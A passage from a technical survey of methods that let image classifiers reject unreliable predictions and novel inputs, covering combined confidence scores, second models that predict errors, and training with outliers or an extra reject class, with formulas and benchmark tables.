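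With these settings, an average S₂ multiplies the doubt by 1.05, a value three standard deviations below average doubles it, and a value six standard deviations below multiplies it by 21. An unusually high S₂ has hardly any effect, because the multiplier can't fall below 1.

In the example with three pictures, let S₂ be the negative of the residual's length. Suppose the length averages 0.4 on familiar images with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is about what a variance of 0.25 in the fourth feature implies.

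| Picture | Doubt (1 − MSP) | Multiplier | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.035 | 1.01 | −0.036 |
| Murky truck | 0.385 | 1.01 | −0.390 |
| Dog | 0.035 | 290 | −10.25 |

The clear cat now ranks above both wrong labels. Confidence identifies the murky truck, and the residual identifies the dog.

The next table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-50 trained on 200 classes. Each column compares correctly labeled familiar images with one group that the system should reject. Near-ImageNet-200 contains ImageNet classes similar to the 200 training classes, and the last column gives the average over nine collections of novel images.

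| Score | Wrong labels on familiar images | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Random noise | Average over novel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.942 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.923 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.443 | 0.401 | 0.913 | 0.585 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.904 | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.926 |

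The residual is very useful against noise, and SIRC gets most of that benefit. On iNaturalist, the residual is worse than guessing, so ViM accepts 57% of the images at the threshold that passes 95% of correct labels, compared with 32% for energy alone. SIRC accepts 34%, almost the same as MSP's 33%, because a residual that looks normal barely changes its score.

SIRC is limited by the scores it combines, however. It doesn't help on Near-ImageNet-200, where a network trained on grasshoppers might be shown a cricket. Xia and Bouganis also acknowledge that the method isn't designed to improve the detection of wrong labels on familiar images, and they expect it to make that task slightly harder. Their later version adds several secondary scores at once, because each helps on only some kinds of novel input.

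### CANARY

SIRC's second score measures whether an image is unusual compared with all the training images. CANARY, Shin and Kim's method, measures whether it is unusual for the class that the network predicted.

Confidence reduces a whole feature vector to one number. At any image, to a first approximation, the confidence changes along only one direction in feature space. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so small movements in the other 767 directions leave its confidence nearly unchanged. Some of those directions may contain signs of an error, though this argument alone doesn't show which.

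CANARY adds information from these directions in four steps, without further training of the network.

1. Remove the main directions. The method takes the features of all the training images that the network labels correctly, finds their average μ, and finds the 512 directions V along which they vary most. The residual of a new image is what remains after removing those directions:

   r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

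   For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.

2. Measure the distance to the predicted class. If the network labels the image "cat", the method compares its residual with those of correctly classified training cats. The distance d(x) is the distance to the 100th nearest of them.

3. Convert both scores to percentiles. The distance becomes s_r, the share of correctly labeled validation images that have a larger distance. The confidence becomes s_m, its percentile among the confidences of the same images. Both now run from 0 to 1, and a low value means that the image is unusual compared with correctly labeled ones.

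4. Combine them. The final score is a weighted sum of logarithms:

   S(x) = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

   The weight w is the one that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images, so the method needs no shifted or novel examples.

Suppose an image's confidence is at the 50th percentile but its distance score is at the 1st, so its features are very unusual for the predicted class. With w = 0.70, the combined score is −1.87, the same as for an image at the 15th percentile on both scores. With w = 0.95, it is −0.89, the same as for an image at the 41st percentile on both. An image farther away than every validation image would have a percentile of zero, which has no logarithm, so a developer has to set a small minimum percentile.

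The comparison with the predicted class matters under natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, Shin and Kim found that it improved on MSP with every network. Distance to the training images as a whole helped less, and with ViT-B/16 it gave worse results than MSP alone.

Removing the main directions seems to matter much less than the method's rationale suggests, and in practice it mainly saves storage. Shin and Kim argue that confidence already reflects the differences between classes along those directions, so a useful second score must exclude them. But when they varied the number of directions removed from none to 90% of the total, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. They explain that redundant information has little effect once the score is combined with MSP.

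CANARY matched or beat MSP by excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests, which covered five networks, each under the 77 covariate shifts. Its largest loss of AUROC in any of these conditions was 0.0002. The table gives the excess AURC multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the shifts; lower is better.

| Network | AUROC of MSP on ordinary images | Weight on MSP | Excess AURC of MSP | Excess AURC of CANARY |
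|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

The reduction is 11% for EfficientNet-B4 and less than 1% for ViT-B/16. The networks whose confidence ranked labels worst on ordinary images gained the most, so a developer can estimate the likely benefit before deployment. Two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning fit this pattern. CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.0042 for the version with the weaker confidence ranking and by 0.0008 for the other. Even for EfficientNet-B4, the average AUROC rose only from 0.832 to 0.841.

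The 382 conditions also provide less independent evidence than a count that high would normally provide, because 75 of the 77 conditions for each network are corrupted versions of the same ImageNet validation images. The weight and percentiles come from the clean versions of those images, but this probably inflates the results very little because there is only one weight to tune. The consistency is still useful to a developer who wants to avoid making a system worse. SIRC with the residual matched CANARY on ResNet-50, but across all five networks it equaled or beat MSP in only 289 conditions.

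For ViT-B/16, the stored training residuals take up only about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring an image adds only about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY misses errors when an image's features look typical of the wrong class, as with the dogs whose features almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The image's distance is then small, its percentile is normal and the combined score stays high. Changing the weight between the two parts of the score would not help, because neither part contains a sign of the error.

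Every picture in the 385 conditions belonged to one of the thousand classes the networks were trained on. The results are therefore evidence about unusual images of known classes, such as blurred photos or drawings of cats. The tests didn't measure how well CANARY would reject images of new classes.

### Two scores with separate thresholds

SIRC and CANARY merge two scores into one number and compare it with one threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues keep the scores apart, so that a label must pass a threshold on each:

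accept when s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

This lets a developer choose a specialized score for each task. In the earlier test with 1,000 familiar photographs and 200 dogs, a threshold on confidence accepts 890 correct labels, 10 wrong ones and 150 dogs. If a threshold on a novelty score then rejects 120 of those dogs and 30 of the correctly labeled photographs, the system accepts 860 correct labels, 10 wrong ones and 30 dogs. Its selective risk falls from 15.2% to 4.4% (40/900), and its coverage of familiar images falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

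Li, Sha and colleagues propose two measures for such systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for "double scoring". DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs with correct labels, and recall, the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the second threshold raises precision from 0.848 to 0.956 and lowers recall from 0.89 to 0.86, so F1 rises from 0.868 to 0.905. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set.

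DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve to two thresholds, one for novelty and one for confidence. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. For example, a strict novelty threshold with a lenient confidence threshold might accept 80% of familiar inputs, and so might the opposite combination. DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage, then averages those risks.

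The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on mixtures of familiar and novel images. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs of scores, both multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better. Selective risk depends on the share of novel images in a test, so the near and far columns shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Scores | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
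| MSP alone | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| ViM alone | 270.5 | 359.4 |
| MSP and ViM, separate thresholds | 198.4 | 321.1 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual), one threshold | 198.9 | 354.7 |

(The figure for MSP alone uses the DS-AURC calculation with MSP in both roles. The ordinary AURC is almost the same.)

Adding ViM to MSP reduces the area by 2% on near OOD inputs and by 13% on far ones. The near OOD result fits Xia and Bouganis's tests, where the residual helped against noise but not against classes similar to those in training. SIRC, which needs only one threshold, does nearly as well on near OOD inputs, but the separate thresholds do clearly better on far ones by this measure.

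Adding a second score can't make the DS-AURC result worse. If the novelty threshold is low enough to accept everything, the system behaves exactly as it would with MSP alone. DS-AURC is calculated from the best threshold setting at each coverage level, and this setting is always one of the options. Li, Sha and colleagues prove that the result can't get worse and present this as an advantage. But it also means that only the size of an improvement can be evidence that a second score is useful.

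Even a random score can appear to help. In the earlier example with ten predictions, the labels at ranks 4 and 9 were wrong, so accepting the top five by confidence gave a selective risk of 20%. Suppose we give each prediction a random number as a second score. Among the top six labels, the wrong one at rank 4 has a one in six chance of getting the lowest random number. If it does, we can set thresholds on the two scores that accept only the other five, and the measured risk at the same coverage would be zero.

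The effect of this kind of luck shrinks as the test set grows, so it is unlikely to explain the 13% reduction on far OOD inputs, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences. On near OOD inputs, GradNorm, which multiplies information from the softmax and the features, had an AURC of 322.5 by itself, far worse than MSP's 202.4. Pairing it with MSP still appeared to improve the AURC slightly, to 201.1.

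The best thresholds also depend on the novel images in the test, which a developer won't have in advance. In one check, Li, Sha and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand on a different collection of novel images. Using two scores still gave a slightly higher F1 than the better single score, 26.0% against 24.9%.

A score that fails at finding wrong labels can still detect novel inputs well when paired with another score. Li, Sha and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with DeiT-B, another vision transformer. Of all the scores they paired with MSP, the Mahalanobis distance worked best, reducing the area from 241.4 to 226.2 on near OOD inputs and from 98.1 to 77.3 on far ones. The distance was used only to detect novelty, while MSP ranked the familiar labels. By contrast, Shin and Kim's result of 0.423 came from using the distance alone to find wrong labels on images from known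 classes.

Separate thresholds for error and novelty have a weakness that adjusting them cannot fix. The optimal rule for mixed traffic adds the chance of error to a weighted measure of novelty, so it can reject an input when both are moderate. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and an input's error and novelty terms are both 0.15. The optimal rule rejects the input because the sum is 0.3, but two separate limits of 0.2 would accept it. Stricter limits would catch this input, but they would also reject inputs with one term at 0.15 and the other near zero, which the optimal rule accepts.

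## Training a second model to judge each prediction

A developer can also train a second model to estimate the chance that the classifier's label is right, which is the probability Chow's rule requires. The classifier labels examples that it didn't train on, the developer marks each label right or wrong, and the second model learns to predict the marks. This task is called reliability classification. The second model can use the classifier's features, its logits or the training examples nearest to the input. Training the second model doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy.

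### Few errors, and none from new classes

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate and the developer has 10,000 held-out examples. The classifier will label about 9,500 of them correctly and 500 incorrectly. A second model that approved every label would also be about 95% accurate without having learned anything, so the developer should evaluate the second model by AUROC or a similar ranking measure instead of by accuracy.

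If the developer keeps 2,000 of the examples for testing, the test set will contain about 100 errors and the training set about 400. A hundred errors allow only a rough measurement, so a second model that catches 70% of errors in general could easily score anywhere from 61% to 79% on the test.

The errors used to train the second model also have to cover many kinds of mistake. With three classes, there are six kinds of confusion, such as labeling a truck "cat", so 500 errors give about 83 examples of each on average. With a thousand classes, there are 999,000 kinds, and 500 errors include at most about one in 2,000 of them. The classifier's training images would help little, because a well-trained network mislabels few of them.

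One common remedy is to give errors more weight in training. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, multiply the loss on each wrong label by

w = log(1 + number of right labels / number of wrong labels)

With 9,500 right labels and 500 wrong ones, the weight w on each wrong label is log 20, or about 3.0. This weight raises the predicted chance of an error. Where the true chance is 0.10, the odds are 1 to 9, but the weighted model learns odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25. The order of the scores doesn't change, but a developer who wants to compare them with a threshold based on the harm an error would do has to undo the weighting first.

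All 10,000 held-out examples come from known classes, so the marks include no dogs, and weighting the examples differently can't change that. Like softmax, a second model trained on these marks estimates only how likely the label is to be right if the input belongs to a known class. It may estimate this better than softmax does, but it couldn't learn whether the input belongs to a known class even from a million more such examples.

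### Choosing what to predict

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) replaced the right-or-wrong mark with a more detailed target. Its second model, ConfidNet, learns to predict the true class probability, the softmax probability the classifier gives to the correct class. This equals the classifier's confidence when its label is right and is lower than the confidence when the label is wrong. The network labeled the murky truck "cat" with a confidence of 0.615, but the true class probability was the 0.373 it gave to "truck".

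With K classes, the label is always right when the true class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below 1/K. Between these limits, the values for right and wrong labels can overlap. With three classes, the murky truck's 0.373 is in this range, and a picture with probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 could have the right label with a true class probability of only 0.36. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

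Nobody knows the correct class of a new input, so ConfidNet estimates this probability from the features. The developer freezes the classifier and trains five more layers on top of its last hidden layer to minimize the squared error. A second stage also adjusts a copy of the earlier layers, so that ConfidNet can learn its own features without changing the classifier's. ConfidNet beat plain confidence and Trust Score in every test on digits, small photographs and road scenes, most clearly with small networks and simple datasets. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making the second network deeper did not improve its performance.

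Training the second model to predict the true class probability is most useful when there are very few errors to train on. Unlike a right-or-wrong label, this probability distinguishes a narrow mistake from a gross one. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the extra information improves error detection in this case.

But the target has a flaw that more data can't remove. A model trained on squared error learns the average of its target, which for ConfidNet is

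Σₖ P(y = k | x) · pₖ

Here pₖ is the classifier's softmax probability for class k. If the classifier is so overconfident that it always gives one class a probability of nearly 1, the target is about 1 for right labels and 0 for wrong ones, so its average is the chance that the label is right, as it should be. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, the average is the sum of their squares. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 give 0.52, and probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 give 0.46. ConfidNet would rank the first label above the second, although the second is more likely to be right.

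This supports the objection in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) that ConfidNet depends on the classifier being overconfident. It also helps explain why later comparisons disagree with the original results.

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) presents RED, a method that starts from the classifier's confidence and learns a correction to it. For each training example, the correction is the mark (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one) minus the confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right label needs a correction of +0.1 and a wrong one needs −0.9. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the correction for a new input by combining the corrections for known examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new input. To measure resemblance, RED compares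 both the raw inputs and the softmax outputs. The final score is the confidence plus the predicted correction.

A Gaussian process also returns a variance, which grows as the input gets less like the training examples. Meanwhile, the predicted correction shrinks towards zero, so RED returns the original confidence for inputs far from the training data.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They ranked eight methods by average precision, which measures what share of flagged labels are wrong, across all thresholds. RED had an average rank of 1.39, compared with 2.93 for plain confidence, 3.92 for Trust Score and 6.13 for ConfidNet. It was significantly better than plain confidence on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. Its relative advantage was largest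 on datasets with few errors, although RED needs at least one error to work.

The gains on images were smaller. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, average precision was 47.1% for confidence and 49.9% for RED. ConfidNet reached only 45.8%, but the researchers gave every method the logits as input, so ConfidNet could not use the features it was designed for.

### Adding neighbors, text and other measurements

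Neighborhood aggregation, a method from Xiong and colleagues, gives the second model information about nearby training examples. For each class, it finds the K training examples nearest to the input and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). A small network combines these similarities with the classifier's probabilities and returns one score per class. The score for the classifier's predicted class is the reliability score.

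This design partly avoids the shortage of errors. Xiong and colleagues train the small network to predict the true class of each held-out example, so it learns from all 10,000 labels rather than mainly from the 500 mistakes. It is in effect a second classifier, and its score for the first classifier's label is used to judge that label. But like the original softmax, it has no output for "none of these". Its scores for the known classes add up to one, so the score for "cat" can be low only if the score for another class, such as "airplane" or "truck", is high.

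The table gives AUROCs for separating right labels from wrong ones. The first two rows use measurements of printed letters, the third uses records of credit card customers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data and classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | ConfidNet | Neighborhood aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
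| Letters, neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.799 | 0.950 |
| Card default, neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.921 | 0.964 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

Neighborhood aggregation matched or beat the other methods in every row, though by very little in half of them. The largest gain needs some caution because the classifier was logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries between letters. A second model that uses neighbors therefore captures much that the classifier can't represent. A developer who gets that result should consider replacing the classifier before adding a second model to it.

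More recent second models combine several kinds of data. ViLU judges the labels of vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space and choose the label whose text is closest to the image. Such a model can label a picture of an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky" with high confidence. ViLU receives the vectors of the image and the predicted label, along with an average of all the candidate labels' vectors, weighted according to the image. It can therefore learn that a label is less reliable when the candidates include a close alternative. It needs only these vectors, so a developer can use it without access to the vision-language model's parameters.

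Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 16 datasets and reported consistent gains over plain confidence, which many earlier learned methods had trouble beating. They also found that training ViLU on whether each prediction was right or wrong worked better than training it to predict the original model's loss. This seems to conflict with the evidence for ConfidNet's more detailed target, the true class probability, which is a simple function of the loss. The amount of data may explain the difference, because detailed targets help when errors are scarce, and Lafon and colleagues used some very large collections of images and captions, which can supply many errors.

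A second model can also use measurements that the first one doesn't output. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes one for systems that estimate depth from images and can mistake flat pictures, such as posters, for real scenes. These systems predict distances instead of classes, but the second model still learns to predict failure. It consists of shallow decision trees whose inputs include the texture and size of the region, the system's confidence and how much the estimate changes when the image is slightly altered. Keeping the 70% of inputs with the best scores cut the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%. The rejected 30% therefore had a failure rate of about 73%. A perfect ranking would have cut the rate among the kept inputs to 7.1%.

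The shortage of errors gets worse when the second model must also identify the kind of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a small model to do this from the internal signals of models that control robots. On one dataset, the rarest kinds had only 6 to 16 failures each, even after the researchers merged the smallest groups. They left that dataset out of the analysis of failure kinds because a single failure would have changed a group's accuracy by several percentage points.

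### Support in the training data

Other methods accept a label only if nearby training examples support it, rather than learning from predictions marked right or wrong. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) takes this idea from the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The classifier's label is the belief, and the training examples justify it.

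Their method looks at one or more layers of the network, usually one near the input and one near the output. In each layer, it collects the labels of all training examples within a fixed distance ε of the new input. If this search finds no examples in any one of the layers, the justification is empty. Otherwise, it is the set of all the labels found. The verdict then depends on how this set compares with the predicted label:

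- "I know" if the set contains only the predicted label.
- "I may know" if it contains the predicted label and at least one other.
- "I don't know" if it doesn't contain the predicted label.

A clear picture of a cat might have only cat pictures nearby, so it gets the verdict "I know". A murky picture with both cats and trucks nearby gets "I may know", and a picture of static with nothing nearby gets "I don't know".

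Searching for neighbors within a fixed distance ε makes an "I don't know" verdict possible, because there may be none that close. A search for the k nearest neighbors always finds k, however far away they are. But ε is hard to choose. If it is very small, every input gets "I don't know", and if it is very large, every input gets "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the value that gives the most "I know" verdicts on held-out data.

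They compared the method with a threshold on softmax confidence, tuned to accept a similar share of clean inputs. Each cell in the table gives the share of inputs accepted, followed by the accuracy on those inputs. The adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool the classifier.

| Test | Softmax threshold | k nearest neighbors | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid data, clean | 66%, 99.5% right | 69%, 99.0% right | 62%, 99.2% right |
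| Power grid data, heavy noise | 93%, 43% right | 78%, 46% right | 0.1%, 75% right |
| MNIST, clean | 62%, 99.8% right | 67%, 99.9% right | 59%, 99.7% right |
| MNIST, adversarial | 85%, 3% right | 22%, 3% right | 0% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 63%, 6% right | 41%, 10% right | 14%, 2% right |

The fixed distance rejected nearly all of the heavily distorted inputs on the first two datasets, while the softmax threshold accepted most of them. But the fixed distance also rejected many clean inputs on both datasets. The MNIST classifier was right on 96% of clean digits, yet the method accepted only 59% of them. None of these tests included a class absent from training. The method would output "I know" for a dog labeled "cat" if dogs had the same features as cats in every layer it examines.

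Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, applied similar ideas to clinical models, using two principles from earlier work by Saria and colleagues. The density principle requires a new patient to resemble the training patients. The researchers compute

density score = 1 − mₓ / m

where m is the number of recorded attributes and mₓ is the number whose values fall outside the borders set by the training patients. With 40 attributes, two unusual values give 0.95. The local-fit principle requires the classifier to have done well on the most similar training patients, for example by being right on at least 75% of them. A prediction has to pass both tests.

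The researchers trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on men only to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, then tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. The two principles together accepted 45% of the predictions, all of which were right. A threshold on the forest's own uncertainty accepted 68%, and 6% of those were wrong.

This result is weaker than it looks. Ten missed deaths are in neither the accepted nor the rejected group in the printed counts, so the accepted group may contain a few errors. More importantly, the accepted group includes only 8 of the 478 patients who died. The method mostly accepted predictions for patients who were likely to survive, and it rejected nearly half of all correct predictions. It also accepted about 44% of the predictions for women and 47% for men, so its acceptance rate barely changed for the group missing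 from training.

The density score checks only one attribute at a time, a limitation that Nicora and colleagues acknowledge. A very tall patient with a very low weight can therefore pass even if no training patient combined the two.

A density test doesn't depend on the classifier, which Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) consider an advantage in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*. They score each input by how poorly the dataset represents it and how much the outcomes of similar examples vary. They argue that training optimizes average performance, so a model's own uncertainty estimate is least trustworthy where data are sparse, for instance for members of a minority group. They found that predictions were consistently worse where their scores were high. But the scores are the same for a good classifier and a bad one trained on the same data, so a developer who wants to reject wrong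 labels still needs information about the classifier's errors, which local fit provides.

### When the second model fails in the same place

A second model is also a classifier, with the two classes "right" and "wrong", and it receives the same novel inputs as the first. Qiu and Miikkulainen object that ConfidNet may therefore return an arbitrary score for an input unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem also applies if the second model is a ReLU network. Its confidence generally approaches 100% as its input is scaled up, and nothing ensures that it will predict "wrong".

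Suppose a classifier's features look the same for dogs as for cats. If a second model uses only those features and approves 95% of the cats labeled "cat", it will also approve about 95% of the dogs. A third model that checks the second would not help if it used the same features.

The most direct answer is to give the second model different information, but it has to be information that the confidence doesn't already contain. Shin and Kim tested a feature-based distance and found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, raised the distance's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone. When they combined the distance with confidence, the benefit was only about 0.2 points, because the confidence already contained most of what the comparison revealed. Separate measurements, such as those for the depth systems, are more promising,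 and so are separate input sources, such as video and motion. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of classifiers combining such sources was lower than that of a single source much more often for wrong labels than for right ones. However, this evidence, like the results for neighborhood aggregation and ViLU, is about mistakes on known classes.

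The method of Virani and colleagues outputs "I don't know" when an input has no training data nearby, whatever the network computes, so the method doesn't have to extrapolate. RED's variance gives a similar warning far from the training data. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given images of house numbers, the variance detected them with an average precision of 86.3%, compared with 83.0% for confidence. Developers have to check the variance separately, because RED's main score returns to plain confidence far from the data, and that confidence may be high. Neither method can flag a novel input whose features lie close to those of a known class.

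The developer can also create artificial failures for training. Liu and colleagues swap some features between two sources, such as video and motion, and train the classifier to treat the result as partly an outlier. The more features they swap, the further the result lies from real examples. Their full method improved AUROC by at most 1.63% over the best earlier methods. This improvement is only indirect evidence for second models, because the method retrains the classifier itself. The artificial failures represent conflicts between sources, so they do not cover a dog whose picture and movements both resemble a cat's.

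Adding real novel examples to the second model's training data supplies the marks that the held-out data lack. In the earlier example, 500 pictures of dogs, all marked "wrong", would double the number of errors. Liu and colleagues warn that training a classifier on outliers has not helped it detect its own mistakes, because the training also compresses its confidence on familiar inputs. Training a second model leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged, so this problem may not arise. It is less certain that a second model trained on dogs would also mark predictions about foxes as wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues' second estimator, which learns from recorded novel inputs, was usually outperformed when the test used a different kind of novel input. Even with examples of the same kind of novel input as the test, Li, Lu and colleagues' linear "oracle" could not fully separate familiar images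 from novel ones.

A developer can test for this failure before deployment by leaving out a known class. For example, the developer could retrain both the classifier and the second model without trucks, then show them trucks. Every label will be wrong, so the share that the second model approves is its failure rate on that class. The test is worth repeating with other classes, because a second model that rejects trucks when they are left out of training may still approve cats when cats are left out.

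## Training the classifier itself to be less sure or to reject

Post-hoc scores and second models depend on the features and logits of an already trained classifier, which a developer can change by retraining it. Ordinary training optimizes only the classifier's predictions on known classes. The first three methods below also train it to give low confidence, or an explicit "none of these", on other inputs.

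### Low confidence on noise

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become highly confident far from their training data, proposed adding a second term for images of noise, which certainly belong to no class. They call the method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Its loss is

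L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[log max pₖ(z)]

where x is a training image, z is a noise image and λ is the weight on the second term. That term is the logarithm of the confidence, so it is lowest when the network splits its probability evenly. In the airplane, cat and truck network, a confidence of 0.97 on a noise image contributes −0.03 and an even split contributes −1.10. The researchers set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

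A network trained in this way may still be confident on images that differ slightly from the noise it saw. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image for the worst case:

L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[max over u near z of log max pₖ(u)]

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "near" means that no pixel changes by more than 0.3. For each noise image, the procedure changes the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to be unsure about the resulting image.

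The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The worst-case noise comes from a longer search of 200 steps.

| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Confidence on noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Confidence on worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Confidence on house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
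| Confidence on CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET lowered confidence on worst-case noise almost to an even split over the ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. On other datasets, test error rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100, and hardly changed on SVHN.

The benefit extended to images of house numbers but not to CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with ACET, so training on noise helps little when novel images resemble the training images.

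The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues had to scale noise by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 8.1 after ordinary training. On the CIFAR-100 network, the factor stayed at 9.9. When they reset the scaled pixels to the valid range, the share of images with confidence above 95% fell from almost 100% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN.

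### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real data from outside the task. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the method for several kinds of model. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

where x′ is an outlier. The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and an even split. With three classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 on an outlier cost 2.85, while an even split costs 1.10.

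The developer has to collect the outliers and remove any pictures of known classes, because the loss would otherwise train the network to be unsure about those classes. The method also relies on the outliers resembling the novel inputs the network will later receive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported that what a model learns from one set of outliers carries over to outliers it has not seen.

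Li, Lu and colleagues found that this was only partly true. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an outlier collection called TIN-597 and compared it with one trained in the ordinary way. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six collections of novel images. It did not help with MNIST digits, probably because digits look unlike the natural photographs in the other collections.

The larger problem was that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on known classes. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, which included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of the same classes from two other collections. It also fell on ordinary test images. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. In the running example, the network might learn to give dogs low confidence but also lose its ability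 to recognize cartoon cats.

The experiment used one small network, one outlier collection and one weight on the second term, so the drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller in other settings. ACET left accuracy nearly unchanged, but Hein and colleagues measured it only on ordinary test images. A developer who tries either method should measure accuracy on shifted images as well as detection of new classes. If most unusual inputs after deployment are blurred or restyled pictures of known classes, outlier exposure could cause more wrong labels than it prevents.

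### An extra class for everything else

The methods above still force the network to divide its probability among the known classes. Adding a class K + 1 for everything else removes this restriction. The network trains on outliers as examples of the new class:

L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[−log pₖ₊₁(x′)]

Suppose a picture produces logits of 1.0 for airplane, 4.0 for cat and 0.5 for truck, which give "cat" a confidence of 0.926. Adding an extra class with a logit of 6.0 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.118 and gives the extra class 0.872. The system can reject the picture because the extra class has the highest probability, or it can use that probability as a reliability score.

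The extra class solves the problem in principle, but the network has to learn what belongs in it. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

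The test used only two kinds of outlier, which made success difficult, and a broader collection would cover more cases. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that an extra class is the most natural way to give a classifier the missing option. But they object that developers often can't collect representative examples, since a self-driving car, for instance, may meet a different kind of novelty each time.

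An ordinary extra class also gives no guarantee far from the training data. Its logit is a linear function of the features, like the others, so any class may win when the features become very large. Rashid and colleagues change this in a method called PreLoad, which computes the extra logit from squared features:

zₖ₊₁ = w · h² + b

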